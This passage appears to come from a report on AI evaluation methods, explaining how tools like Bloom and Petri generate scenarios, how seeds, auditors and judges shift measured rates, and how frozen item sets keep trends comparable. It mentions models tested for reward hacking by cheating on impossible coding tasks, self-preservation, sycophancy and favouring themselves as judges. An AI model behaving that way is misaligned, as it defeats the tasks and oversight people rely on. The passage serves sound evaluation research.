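Some evaluators store a description of the behaviour and have AI models write new scenarios from it. In Bloom, an open tool from Anthropic, the researcher supplies a "seed" file containing the description, any examples and the settings. A model drafts scenarios, then plays the user and simulates the environment while the model under test responds. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and the main result is the share that score at least 7.

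Two runs with the same seed produce different scenarios, but Gupta and colleagues found that the rates of a behaviour usually varied little between runs. They tested 16 models for four behaviours, such as encouraging users' delusions, and generated three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. For nine of ten odd behaviours, the tool also distinguished models instructed to show the behaviour from ordinary ones. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often.

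Changing the settings can have a much larger effect. One altered model grew steadily more cheerful during a conversation. Its average score was about 6 points higher than the ordinary model's when Claude Opus 4.1 ran the conversations, but only about 1 point higher when GPT-5 ran them. In a test of whether models favour themselves as judges, rankings agreed fairly well when the number of examples changed (0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well when the tool's reasoning effort changed (0.38). Gupta and colleagues say that anyone citing a Bloom result should cite its seed too.

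Experiments with Petri, a related tool, show how much a score can change while the tested model stays the same. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) varied the background material they gave the auditor, the model that writes and conducts the scenarios. In one pairing of auditor and tested model, giving the auditor records of the tested model's behaviour on a related test raised the average score for "reward hacking", here meaning cheating on impossible coding tasks, from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. In another pairing, giving the auditor real program code lowered the average from 4.8 to 1.3. Most of the increase also appeared when the auditor received only the abstract of the paper behind the related test. Each average came from about 20 conversations, and there was no consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests. But a developer who updated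 the auditor's material from one year to the next could easily mistake the effect for a change in the assistant.

Generated knowledge questions have a similar weakness. *YourBench* (2025) used Wikipedia pages to create new versions of seven MMLU subjects. Eight models ranked in the same order on the new questions as on the originals, but their scores were consistently lower. The new questions could replace the old ones for ranking models, but continuing a trend would require linking the two sets of scores.

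Freezing the scenarios makes repeated runs more comparable. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes generating a Bloom set on self-preservation once and using it for every model. The researchers requested 40 scenarios, got 36 valid ones, and audited one model three times to estimate the noise. The conversations could still differ because the auditor responds to what the tested model says. A frozen set can also go stale.

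To keep a trend comparable, the evaluator can run both a frozen set of items and a newly generated one on the same models at each update. The evaluator can also change only one of the generator, auditor and judge at a time. Suppose an unchanged assistant shows harmful behaviour in 8% of conversations with the old auditor and 12% with the new one. If the samples are large enough to rule out chance, the 4 extra points come from the auditor, and the evaluator should adjust for this difference before comparing the new assistant with last year's.
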